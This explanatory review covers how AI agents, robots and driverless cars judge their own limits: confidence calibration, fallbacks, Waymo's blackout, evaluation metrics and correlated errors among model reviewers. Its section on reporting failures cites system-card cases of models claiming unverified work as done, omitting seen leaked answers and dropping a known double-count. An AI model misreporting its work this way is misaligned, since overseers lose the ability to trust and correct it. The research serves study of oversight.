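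An agent's confidence can be informative even when a separate call asks for it. Li and colleagues used such a call to ask Qwen3.5-122B for its confidence after each step, and the confidence still became informative at the end. Asking the agent that did the work does not always help. Most of the coding agents that Barkan and colleagues tested did not rank tasks significantly better after submitting their work than before.

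The most plausible explanation is that the agent has more evidence than a new reviewer. An agent that has just finished a task can use the dead ends and error messages it met along the way, while a new reviewer sees only a tidy patch and can't run it. This is still a guess, but researchers could test it by comparing three kinds of reviewer on the same patches: those that see only the patch, those that also see the history, and those that can run tests.

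It may also be easier to check an answer than a patch. If a question asks for the headmaster who taught a Nobel laureate, a search agent can check any candidate it finds against each clue. A patch can do everything the task description asks and still break something else in the project. In the search experiments, final confidence was 15 points above its earlier average when the answer was right and 6 points below it when the answer was wrong. This pattern would make sense if agents often notice by the end that some clues don't fit, but nobody has tested that explanation.

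For search tasks, final confidence compares well with methods that use much more compute. Li and colleagues had two models attempt each question eight times and measured how well the answers agreed. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.92, while the best agreement measure reached 0.84. Agreement did better only on Humanity's Last Exam, where it reached 0.82 for GLM-4.7, compared with 0.74 for final confidence.

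### How search and code tools affect confidence

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) examined whether the type of tool affects an agent's confidence. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, factual questions with a search tool and mathematics problems with a tool for running code. The model answered first without the tool, then when prompted to use it, and finally after reinforcement learning to use it. The table gives its average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

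| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| MATH-500 | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Agents were more confident in their wrong answers when they used search and less confident when they used code. The differences between no tool and trained tool use were statistically significant. Xuan and colleagues suggest that this is because code can visibly fail. A program with a mistake may stop with an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, and the agent may trust its answer because it searched.

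The experiment doesn't test this mechanism. The search questions were factual and the code questions mathematical, so the subject changed along with the tool. Confidence without tools was already 97% in mathematics, which left little room for it to rise. Prompting the model to use code also cut its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63% to 49%, so some of the lower confidence may reflect trouble using the tool. A better test would give the same questions to agents with different tools, or hide the error messages. Even the trained code agents were overconfident, with almost 90% confidence in their wrong answers.

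The search result is compatible with the AUROC of 0.85 because Li's search agents were also very overconfident, though they ranked their answers well.

Xuan and colleagues also trained search agents to state their confidence more accurately. They first tried RLCR, the reward with a Brier term. Under RLCR, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns at most $p^2$ on average. Raising $p$ from 5% to 10% then adds less than 0.01 to the reward, so the model has little incentive to improve its answers to hard questions. Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on NQ fell from 0.53 to 0.09, but its accuracy also fell, from 43% to 22%.

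They therefore designed a reward that keeps right and wrong answers apart. For a stated confidence $q$,

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \beta_1\bigl(1-(1-q)^2\bigr) & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If both weights equal $\beta$, the average reward is

$$p + \beta p^2 - \beta(q-p)^2$$

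The model still maximises its expected reward by stating $q = p$, but raising $p$ from 5% to 10% now adds at least 0.05 to that reward. If the weights differ, the best $q$ is no longer exactly $p$. With this reward, accuracy on NQ was 46% and the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. The ECE was 0.30, so the agent remained overconfident. Training also helped the code agent, but its ECE on the two sets of AIME problems stayed above 0.5.

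### Failing to notice an error and failing to report it

An agent's account of its work can be wrong because the agent missed an error, or because it found one and left it out. A better review might catch missed errors, but leaving out a known error is a failure of reporting. It is hard to tell which happened from the final message alone.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published with the models in June, contains examples of both. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards, and most of the honesty tests used Mythos 5. Anthropic used Claude to search 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version for clear mistakes. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or verified when it was not.

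In one of the 41 cases, the model was monitoring a software release and reported that it had seen no errors. It had searched for only one type of error and failed to notice 77,000 errors of another type accumulating. In one of the 16, the model said it had verified a revenue report "end-to-end", but it had never run the report, which failed as soon as the user tried it. The record of the model's actions showed that it had skipped this step, so it could have reported honestly without investigating further.

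Two of Anthropic's tests help separate these failures. In one, the model had to analyse data that contained a flaw or that the existing code handled badly. Mythos 5 identified the problem every time, but was less explicit about it than the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. For example, one script treated missing ages as 0. Opus 4.8 corrected this and told the user, whereas Mythos 5 kept the zeros as an existing "convention" but mentioned that they lowered the average.

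The other test only asks the model to summarise a record of coding work with obvious failures, such as tests that did not pass. Anthropic chose records in which another model had ended with a misleading summary. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Mythos 5 left them out much less often, though slightly more often than Opus 4.8. The records are shorter than those in which Anthropic sees such failures in practice, and the work is not the model's own, which may make its faults easier to report.

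The clearest evidence of a reporting failure comes from tasks in which the model could come across leaked answers. Even when instructed to report any leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen one. Yet when asked directly in a follow-up message, Claude models admitted it in the vast majority of cases, so the information was still available to them. Describing the use of leaked answers as "cheating" made the models less likely to mention it in their final explanation.

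Newer models have improved in some respects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model is much better at disclosing important facts and its own poor work. It sometimes confessed to problems in an over-dramatic or distracting way. But it also stated answers confidently in a surprising number of cases where it was unsure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, says that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than its predecessors. However, it more often follows instructions to state things it knows are false, if it judges them fairly harmless.

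An early version of Opus 5 failed to report a problem it had clearly identified. While auditing expenses, it found that two rules applied to the same receipt, so adding both charges would count it twice. It wrote in its reasoning that it would include both and note the overlap, but the final report gave the total without the note. Anthropic also used a tool that translates the model's activations into text, and the output included phrases such as "the grader likely won't care". The tool's output can be made up, so the written reasoning is much stronger evidence that the model had found the problem.

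Most of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, often with Claude as the judge, and some of the tests are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between recent models. Smyth and colleagues still found that reporting failures were common in their file reviews, which included models from several developers. In such cases, asking the agent how likely it is to have succeeded may be less useful than asking which files it opened and which tests it ran, because ordinary software can check those answers against the record of its tool calls.

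## Deciding what the system does after a warning

A warning is useful only if the system has something better to do than carry on. The system's *fallback* is whatever it does instead, such as asking a question or stopping. The best choice depends on how likely the warning is to be correct, how much time is left and whether anyone is free to help.

### What each fallback costs

| Fallback | Main cost | Time needed | How it can go wrong |
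|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The task stays undone or someone else does it | Almost none | Nobody picks up the task |
| Ask a question | A person's attention and a pause | Seconds to hours | Nobody answers |
| Retry | Another attempt | About as long as the first attempt | The system repeats its mistake |
| Switch to a simpler mode | Slower or more limited service | Little, if the mode is ready | The simpler mode relies on the same faulty part |
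| Stop safely | An interrupted task and a machine in the way | Seconds for a car | There is no safe place to stop |
| Hand over to a person | The person's time | Enough for the person to understand the situation | The person isn't ready |

Some of these fallbacks are available only at certain moments. An agent that has moved half of a company's customer records can no longer abstain, because it has to finish the move, undo it or leave the records in a state that someone can repair. Retrying suits the search agents described earlier, since a failed search changes nothing. Switching mode can give the system more time to use another fallback. For example, a car that has halved its speed can brake to a stop in a quarter of the distance.

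The comparison works like Chow's rule, with more options. Suppose a failure causes a loss of 100 and a warning means a 15% chance of failure, so carrying on causes an average loss of 15. If a person can prevent the failure and asking them causes a loss of 5, the system should ask. That loss must include the wait, so if everyone is busy and the delay raises it to 20, the system should carry on.

Waiting is much easier for some systems than for others. A coding agent that is unsure whether to delete a folder can leave it in place and wait all night for an answer, while a self-driving car on a motorway may have only a few seconds.

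### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose 1% of runs fail, and a monitor catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the successes. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 fail and the monitor catches 9 of them. It also flags about 50 of the 990 successful runs. The share of warnings that are real is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90}{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%$$

The same monitor looks much better in a test with many failures:

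| Runs that fail | Warnings per 1,000 runs | Warnings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 95% |
| 10% | 135 | 67% |
| 1% | 59 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 2% |

Researchers often test robot monitors on about equal numbers of successes and failures, so an engineer has to redo this calculation with the failure rate expected in use. Making the robot fail less often also makes the monitor's warnings less trustworthy, unless the monitor improves too.

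If only 15% of flagged runs would actually fail, the warning may still be acceptable when a person can quickly check each one. That takes 6.5 checks for each failure caught, which is worthwhile if a failure is worse than the effort of 6.5 checks. But if the system abandons every flagged run, it loses about 50 good runs to avoid 9 failures.

A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it performs as well as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, 77% of the warnings that pass both checks are real, and those warnings catch 81% of the failures. Two monitors that use the same camera will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence.

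False alarms also change how people respond. If only 15% of warnings are real, someone who dismisses every warning unread is right 85% of the time, and about one in five sets of ten warnings contains no real failure. If people start checking only half of the warnings, chosen at random, the share of failures caught falls from 90% to 45%.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026), a study of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, provides some evidence on how people respond to frequent requests. By default, users have to approve each of the agent's actions. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they had not simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic's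 interpretation is that users change strategy as they gain experience, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The study doesn't show how many real problems users missed, so it is only indirect evidence about ignored alarms.

### KnowNo and when a robot should ask

A robot asks fewer pointless questions if it asks only when several actions seem reasonable. KnowNo, a method that Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help*, uses conformal calibration to decide when that is the case. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model plans the next action:

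1. The model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and a few examples, then writes four possible actions, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model chooses among the five letters, and the software records the probability of each.
3. The researchers have already done this for 400 scenarios in which they know the right option. From the probabilities of those right options they set a threshold.
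4. The robot keeps every option whose probability reaches the threshold.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose. If the answer is E, the person supplies the missing action, and if the right option is not in the set, the person stops the robot.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If the plastic bowl gets a probability of 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, the robot asks which bowl to use. If the instruction mentions plastic and that option gets 0.9, the robot goes ahead. Labelling the options with letters matters because the probability of a written plan depends heavily on its length, so a long correct plan could score lower than a short wrong one.

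If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses wrongly only when the right option is below the threshold. So if the threshold excludes the right option in at most 15% of cases, at least 85% of the plans are correct. The researchers use a stricter version of this guarantee, which allows a 1% chance that it fails because of an unlucky set of calibration scenarios.

In a task with three independent decisions that are each right 85% of the time, all three are right only 61% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore score each calibration task by the lowest probability that the right option received at any step, so that a threshold set from these scores covers the whole task.

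They tested KnowNo with PaLM-2L, a Google model from 2023. One robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, and another robot handled objects in an office kitchen. The "uncalibrated set" method in the table adds options, most probable first, until their total probability reaches a target. The researchers tuned that target so that it and KnowNo would choose equally good plans.

| Task | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Decisions with help |
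|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food | Uncalibrated set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting food | No help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Uncalibrated set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | No help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo asked less often to reach the same plan quality, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the sorting trials. Many of these questions were justified, because the researchers had told the model only some of the person's tastes.

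The guarantee covers the robot and its helper together, so it is weak evidence of what the model knows. GPT-3.5 tended to prefer options D and E and avoid A and B, but it still met the 85% target in tests without a robot. It did this by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L. When two systems have the same guarantee, how often they ask for help is a more informative comparison.

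The kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of cases but completed only 76% of the tasks. The guarantee assumes that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out the chosen action and that the person answers faithfully. If the person answered 5% of the questions wrongly, the share of right plans in the kitchen could fall by about 3 percentage points. Later monitors such as Sentinel apply conformal calibration to the robot's movements, which KnowNo does not cover, but they use it to limit false alarms rather than failures.

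### How often coding agents ask

Claude Code has no such threshold and decides for itself when to ask. In the Anthropic study, it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than people interrupted it. According to the software company Cosmic, the figures for the most complex tasks were questions in 16.4% of turns and interruptions in 7.1%.

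Many of these stops have little to do with the limits of the agent's competence. In 35% of cases the agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13%. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or correct the agent (32%), which suggests that the agent sometimes should have asked but didn't. Claude itself sorted the stops and interruptions into these categories.

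Claude asks questions more often on complex tasks. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needlessly. Complex tasks also involve more decisions, so an agent that asked at random points would probably ask more often on them too. A better test would check whether the answers to its questions changed the result. Yang and colleagues come closer to this in their delegation experiments, where they check each choice against whether the model could have solved the problem.

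Questions can also cause longer delays in long runs. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. Someone who starts such a run has probably gone to do something else, so a question asked after 40 minutes may go unanswered for hours. It is better for the agent to ask what it can at the start and, if it has to ask something later, to continue with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

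Confirmation is most valuable before an irreversible action. Claude classified only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for confirmation only before those would ask about once in 125 calls, and a person could reasonably be expected to read each request. The agent or its software would have to recognise which actions are irreversible.

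### Handing over to a driver

A driver who has been reading has to look up, understand the traffic and take the controls. Suppose this takes ten seconds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in that time. If its sensors stop detecting the road 100 metres before an obstacle, the driver has less than three seconds, so the car needs a fallback that does not depend on the driver.

United Nations Regulation 157 sets out what an automated lane-keeping system must do when it needs the driver to take over. These systems drive the car while the driver may do other things, and a version of the regulation in force since January 2023 raised their maximum speed to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*. According to the regulation's introduction, in a copy published by MarkLines, the system must manage all situations, including failures. When it needs the driver, it issues a *transition demand*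 and immediately switches off any built-in screen the driver is using for something else. If the driver does not respond properly, the system must be able to stop the car.

A separate United Nations regulation leaves responsibility with the driver when a system only assists. Tesla's Full Self-Driving also relies on a driver who is already watching the road, which is why its late warnings matter so much.

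Governments voted for a broader set of rules, Regulation 185, in June 2026, but it is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them objected. A UN official quoted by CTV News expects it to take effect in January 2027.

AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a company's summary of the closely related global rules, describes separate requirements for systems that can hand control to a driver and systems that cannot. A system that relies on a driver must check that the driver is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself into a *mitigated risk condition*. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal for the UN's guidance, says that both kinds of system must aim to stop in a safe place,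 within the traffic rules, after leaving the conditions they were designed for.

The details of handover are still under discussion. A later proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the safety group ETSC, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the car to move to the mitigated risk condition itself when there is too little time for a handover, instead of starting the switch-off procedure.

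Regulation 185 relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A manufacturer that relies on drivers to take over will therefore need good evidence that they can do so in the time its warnings give them.

### When a whole fleet asks at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm it was safe to go, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early on,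 out of caution, and they had worked during smaller outages.

This time there were too many requests. In a filing to the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, which left some cars standing at dark intersections. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes later.

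This can happen suddenly. Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote workers, who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. If each car drives for 30 minutes between requests, the fleet makes about 27 requests a minute and hardly any car has to wait. If each car drives for only 10 minutes between requests, the queue grows until 400 cars are standing still and each request takes about 10 minutes. The queue then stops growing, because the 400 cars still moving make only 40 requests a minute. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide in March, but not how many were on duty during the power cut.

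Between noon and 11 p.m., the cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. Waymo says that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and that some stops had other causes, such as congestion. The figure therefore overstates the number caused by dark signals.

The stops still did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) identifies 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, including one that lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, since most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m. The agency says its records probably miss many incidents, and the effects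 of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That seems right, because it is sensible for a single uncertain car to wait a few seconds for confirmation. The plan for handling requests failed because one event caused many cars to request confirmation at the same time. False-alarm rates measured on ordinary days would not have predicted this. The cars could also block each other, and according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, such a jam may be hard to clear with remote assistance that treats each car as independent.

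Waymo has since updated its whole fleet. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and its director of product management told ABC7 News that cars there no longer need to ask remote workers about dark signals. This removes the queue and the human check. Whether that is safe depends on how often the workers had told a car not to go, which Waymo's filing does not report. If they almost always approved, the check mostly caused delay.

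Waymo's staff now also get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, so they can react sooner than they did in December. In an earthquake or a flood, the cars might send requests about something else, such as a blocked road. An alert based on the total number of requests and the time cars spend waiting would cover those cases too.

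## Testing a claim that a system knows its limits

Waymo's confirmation requests worked in small power cuts and failed in a large one. A claim that a system knows its limits is only as good as the conditions in which someone tested it. A sound test has six steps:

1. Define failure without relying on the system's own account. For a refund, query the database.
2. Fix the moment at which the system gives its estimate, and record the estimate before anyone knows the outcome.
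3. Include cases from changed conditions as well as ordinary ones.
4. Compare the estimates with trivial predictors, such as the overall success rate, the type of task or the number of steps taken so far.
5. Report calibration and discrimination separately, with intervals.
6. Let the system act on the signal, and measure what changes.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, carried out several of these steps with 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each attempt.

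### Failure, timing and changed conditions

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, such as wrong reference answers. When Rabanser and colleagues removed these tasks, most agents' confidence looked more accurate, and calibration improved most. A faulty answer key makes a system look overconfident. Suppose an agent is right in 90% of the cases where it states 90%. If the key marks a tenth of its right answers as wrong, its measured success rate in those cases is only 81%.

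Because the agents rated their work after finishing, these results don't show whether they could have declined the right tasks beforehand. A tester who collects estimates at several moments should decide in advance which moment to use for the main result, since picking the best of several noisy scores will usually overstate how well an agent judges its own competence.

To test agents under changed conditions, the researchers reworded the instructions with typos and abbreviations, renamed data fields, and made tools fail. Most agents handled the renamed fields and failing tools well, but rewording greatly reduced several models' accuracy on GAIA. The tool test was fairly mild. The injector started a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried the call up to three times, so a fault reached the agent in only about 2% of calls.

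The robustness scores compare accuracy with and without the changes. A test of self-knowledge would also record the agent's confidence in the changed runs. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% and average confidence stays at 80%, the agent's confidence does not reflect the change. The test should count failures rather than unfamiliar inputs, because it is disputed whether a system should be less confident about everything unfamiliar.

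### A high AUROC from difficulty alone

As with the two programming tasks of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, an agent can get a high AUROC just by knowing which tasks are hard. Suppose it succeeds at 45 of 50 easy tasks and 5 of 50 hard ones, and states 90% for every easy task and 10% for every hard one. Its calibration is perfect, and its Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.25 for stating 50% every time. The AUROC comes from pairing each success with each failure:

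| Success | Failure | Pairs | Score per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task | Hard task | 2,025 | 1 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 225 | 0.5 |
| Hard task | Hard task | 225 | 0.5 |
| Hard task | Easy task | 25 | 0 |

The total is 2,250 out of 2,500, so the AUROC is 0.90, although within each group it is only 0.5.

The estimates are still useful for choosing tasks, but not for choosing which finished work to check. A reviewer who used them to pick ten of the easy tasks for review would find one of the five failures on average, the same as by picking at random.

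The AUROC also depends on the mixture of tasks. With 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones, the same agent would score 0.74. Comparing AUROCs from different benchmarks is therefore risky, and so is expecting a benchmark's AUROC in a job where all the tasks are about equally hard.

A trivial predictor that uses only a task's label, easy or hard, also scores 0.90 on the original mixture, so the agent's estimates add nothing to that label. Real tasks rarely come with such a label, but another model's success rate can replace it. A tester can also report the within-task AUROC.

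(Ties matter too. Giving them half credit is usual, but the formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives them none, which would turn 0.90 into 0.81. An agent that always stated 95% would score 0.5 by the usual rule and 0 by theirs.)

### How many tasks a test needs

A hundred tasks are too few for most comparisons. Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.62 for GPT-5.2-Codex, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.75, so the true value could be anywhere from chance level to quite useful.

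The interval narrows with the square root of the number of tasks. By a standard approximation, 400 tasks with the same success rate would narrow it to about 0.56 to 0.68. Its width depends most on how often the rarer outcome occurs. GPT-5.2-Codex had a fairly even split of 35 successes and 65 failures. If an agent succeeded at 95 of 100 tasks, an AUROC of 0.62 would have an interval from roughly 0.39 to 0.85, because there would be only five failures. More reliable agents therefore need much larger tests. Adding hard tasks produces more failures, but also makes a high AUROC easier to get from difficulty alone.

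Repeating tasks only partly makes up for having few of them. Five attempts at each of 26 tasks give 130 results, but these provide little more information than 26 results would if the agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails any given task. The confidence interval should therefore come from resampling whole tasks rather than single attempts.

### Better calibration without better discrimination

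Rabanser and colleagues report ECE, AUROC and the Brier score for each agent, and use one minus the Brier score as their overall measure of predictability. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models, but all the agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench, and Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA. Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

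They suggest that failure is easier to recognise on τ-bench because the agent has a limited set of actions and gets reactions from a simulated customer. That is plausible, but with 26 tasks, the improvement there could also be partly due to chance.

Calibration can also improve just because agents succeed more often. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence for every task. If its success rate rises from 50% to 80%, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and its Brier score from 0.41 to 0.17, although it still cannot tell its successes from its failures. A predictor that always states the success rate would have Brier scores of 0.25 and then 0.16, better than the agent's both times. Without that comparison, a trend in Brier scores may partly reflect a change in how often agents succeed.

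### Measuring the effect of acting on the signal

Suppose an agent fails 30% of its tasks and hands a fifth of them to a person who always succeeds. If it hands over only tasks it would have failed, the failure rate drops to 10%. If it picks at random, the rate still drops to 24%. An agent whose failure rate drops to 22% may therefore seem good at judging its limits, even though random handoffs would have produced six of the eight points of improvement. A tester can measure the benefit of self-assessment by comparing the agent with a version that asks for help equally often but at random. The tests of Daftry's drone lacked this control.

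If the operating threshold is known, the error rate and coverage at that threshold are the most useful figures. Researchers who compare methods without a particular threshold in mind usually average over all thresholds by computing the area under the risk-coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this area gives far too much weight to a few confident errors.

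The area under the risk-coverage curve is most sensitive to errors at the confident end, because selective risk divides the number of errors by the number of cases answered, which is small there. Suppose ten cases are ranked from most to least confident. Moving an error from first place to second lowers the area by 0.1, while moving one from ninth to tenth lowers it by only about 0.011, although each move corrects the order of one pair.

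Traub and colleagues divide by the total number of cases instead, including those the system would decline. Both moves then lower the area by 0.01. The resulting measure, AUGRC, is the average rate of undetected failures over all thresholds. With accuracy $a$, it equals

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term falls when the ranking improves. The second depends only on accuracy and remains even with a perfect ranking. An agent that is right 80% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.75 has an AUGRC of 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. AUGRC therefore always improves when accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same, which is not true of the older area.

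Switching measures changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets. On CIFAR-10, the older measure gave a better score to a method with both lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking. Many of the confident errors that caused this result were on ambiguous or wrongly labelled images, so the older measure also amplifies labelling mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues used the older measure to compare detectors, and some of their closer results might change order under the new one.

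### Averages that hide groups

Abstaining can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five datasets where classifiers rely on misleading shortcuts. In chest X-rays, for example, a classifier may recognise fluid around the lungs by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. It then tends to miss patients who have fluid but no tube, the ones who may still need a diagnosis.

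Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers answered fewer cases. On MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20. On CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, accuracy for the worst group fell because the classifier was more confident in its errors in that group than in its correct answers.

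Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with an imaginary one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the imaginary ones on the worst group. Training a classifier to be about equally accurate for every group mostly solved the problem, but this requires knowing the groups during training. A tester should at least report accuracy and coverage for every group that matters to the intended use, with enough cases in each.

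### Shared blind spots

A monitor that uses the same features or weights as the system can miss the same things the system misses. This is why the feature-based detector described earlier could hardly tell dogs from familiar objects.

Suppose a system fails 100 times. In 60 of those failures its features contain signs of trouble, and in the other 40 they look normal. A monitor that reads the features catches 90% of the 60 and none of the 40, so it catches 54 failures. A second monitor that reads the same features might catch 5 more, and no number of such monitors can catch more than 60 in total. A different sensor that catches only half of all failures would be a poor monitor on its own, but if it catches half of the 46 that the first monitor missed, the two together catch 77.

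If engineers build the test set only from failures that the monitor flagged, the test will leave out the failures it missed and make the monitor look more reliable than it is. They should also check a random sample of the runs it didn't flag, using evidence that the monitor doesn't use.

Checking with different sensors, data or tools, such as radar in fog or a database query, avoids part of this problem. *Blind Spots* (2026), which compares small and frontier models on command-line tasks, proposes reviewers that write and run their own tests on the final state of the environment instead of reading a record of the work. Kaddour and colleagues' patch reviewers could not run code, so this approach would probably have helped them. But if the reviewer misreads the task in the same way as the agent, its tests will check for the wrong behaviour and pass.

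### Whether different models make different mistakes

Much of the evidence suggests that using another company's model as the reviewer does not ensure independent judgement. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Part of the difference is probably because some wrong options are more tempting than others. However, more accurate models agreed more often on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as capability increases.

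The pattern seems to hold for more recent models used as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), models chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. If two judges each err on 8% of cases, that correlation means both err on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent. So when a given judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

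For $n$ judges with an average error correlation of $\rho$, the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Six frontier judges had an average correlation of 0.44, which makes them equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. Adding five small open-weight judges raised that figure to 3.8, because their errors were less like those of the frontier models. The mixed group's majority vote was more accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone on one dataset, but less accurate on another, where it was right 91.5% of the time compared with 93.3% for the three models.

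These errors also undermine the first step of a test if a language model decides what counts as failure. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks their wrong answers as right when it would have made the same mistake. An agent that is confident in an error the judge shares then looks well calibrated.

Other evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether agents' work met specific requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% in research tasks and 21% in coding tasks. This may be compatible with the judges' high correlation, because overlap depends on how often the judges err. If overlap means the number of cases both judges got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, two independent judges that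 are each wrong on 30% of cases would overlap by about 18%. The type of task may matter too, since models can be too strict or too lenient about a requirement in different ways.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 43% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by a different model raised this to 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Planted errors are also a weak test of shared blind spots, because another copy of Claude is most likely to miss the mistakes that Claude makes by itself.

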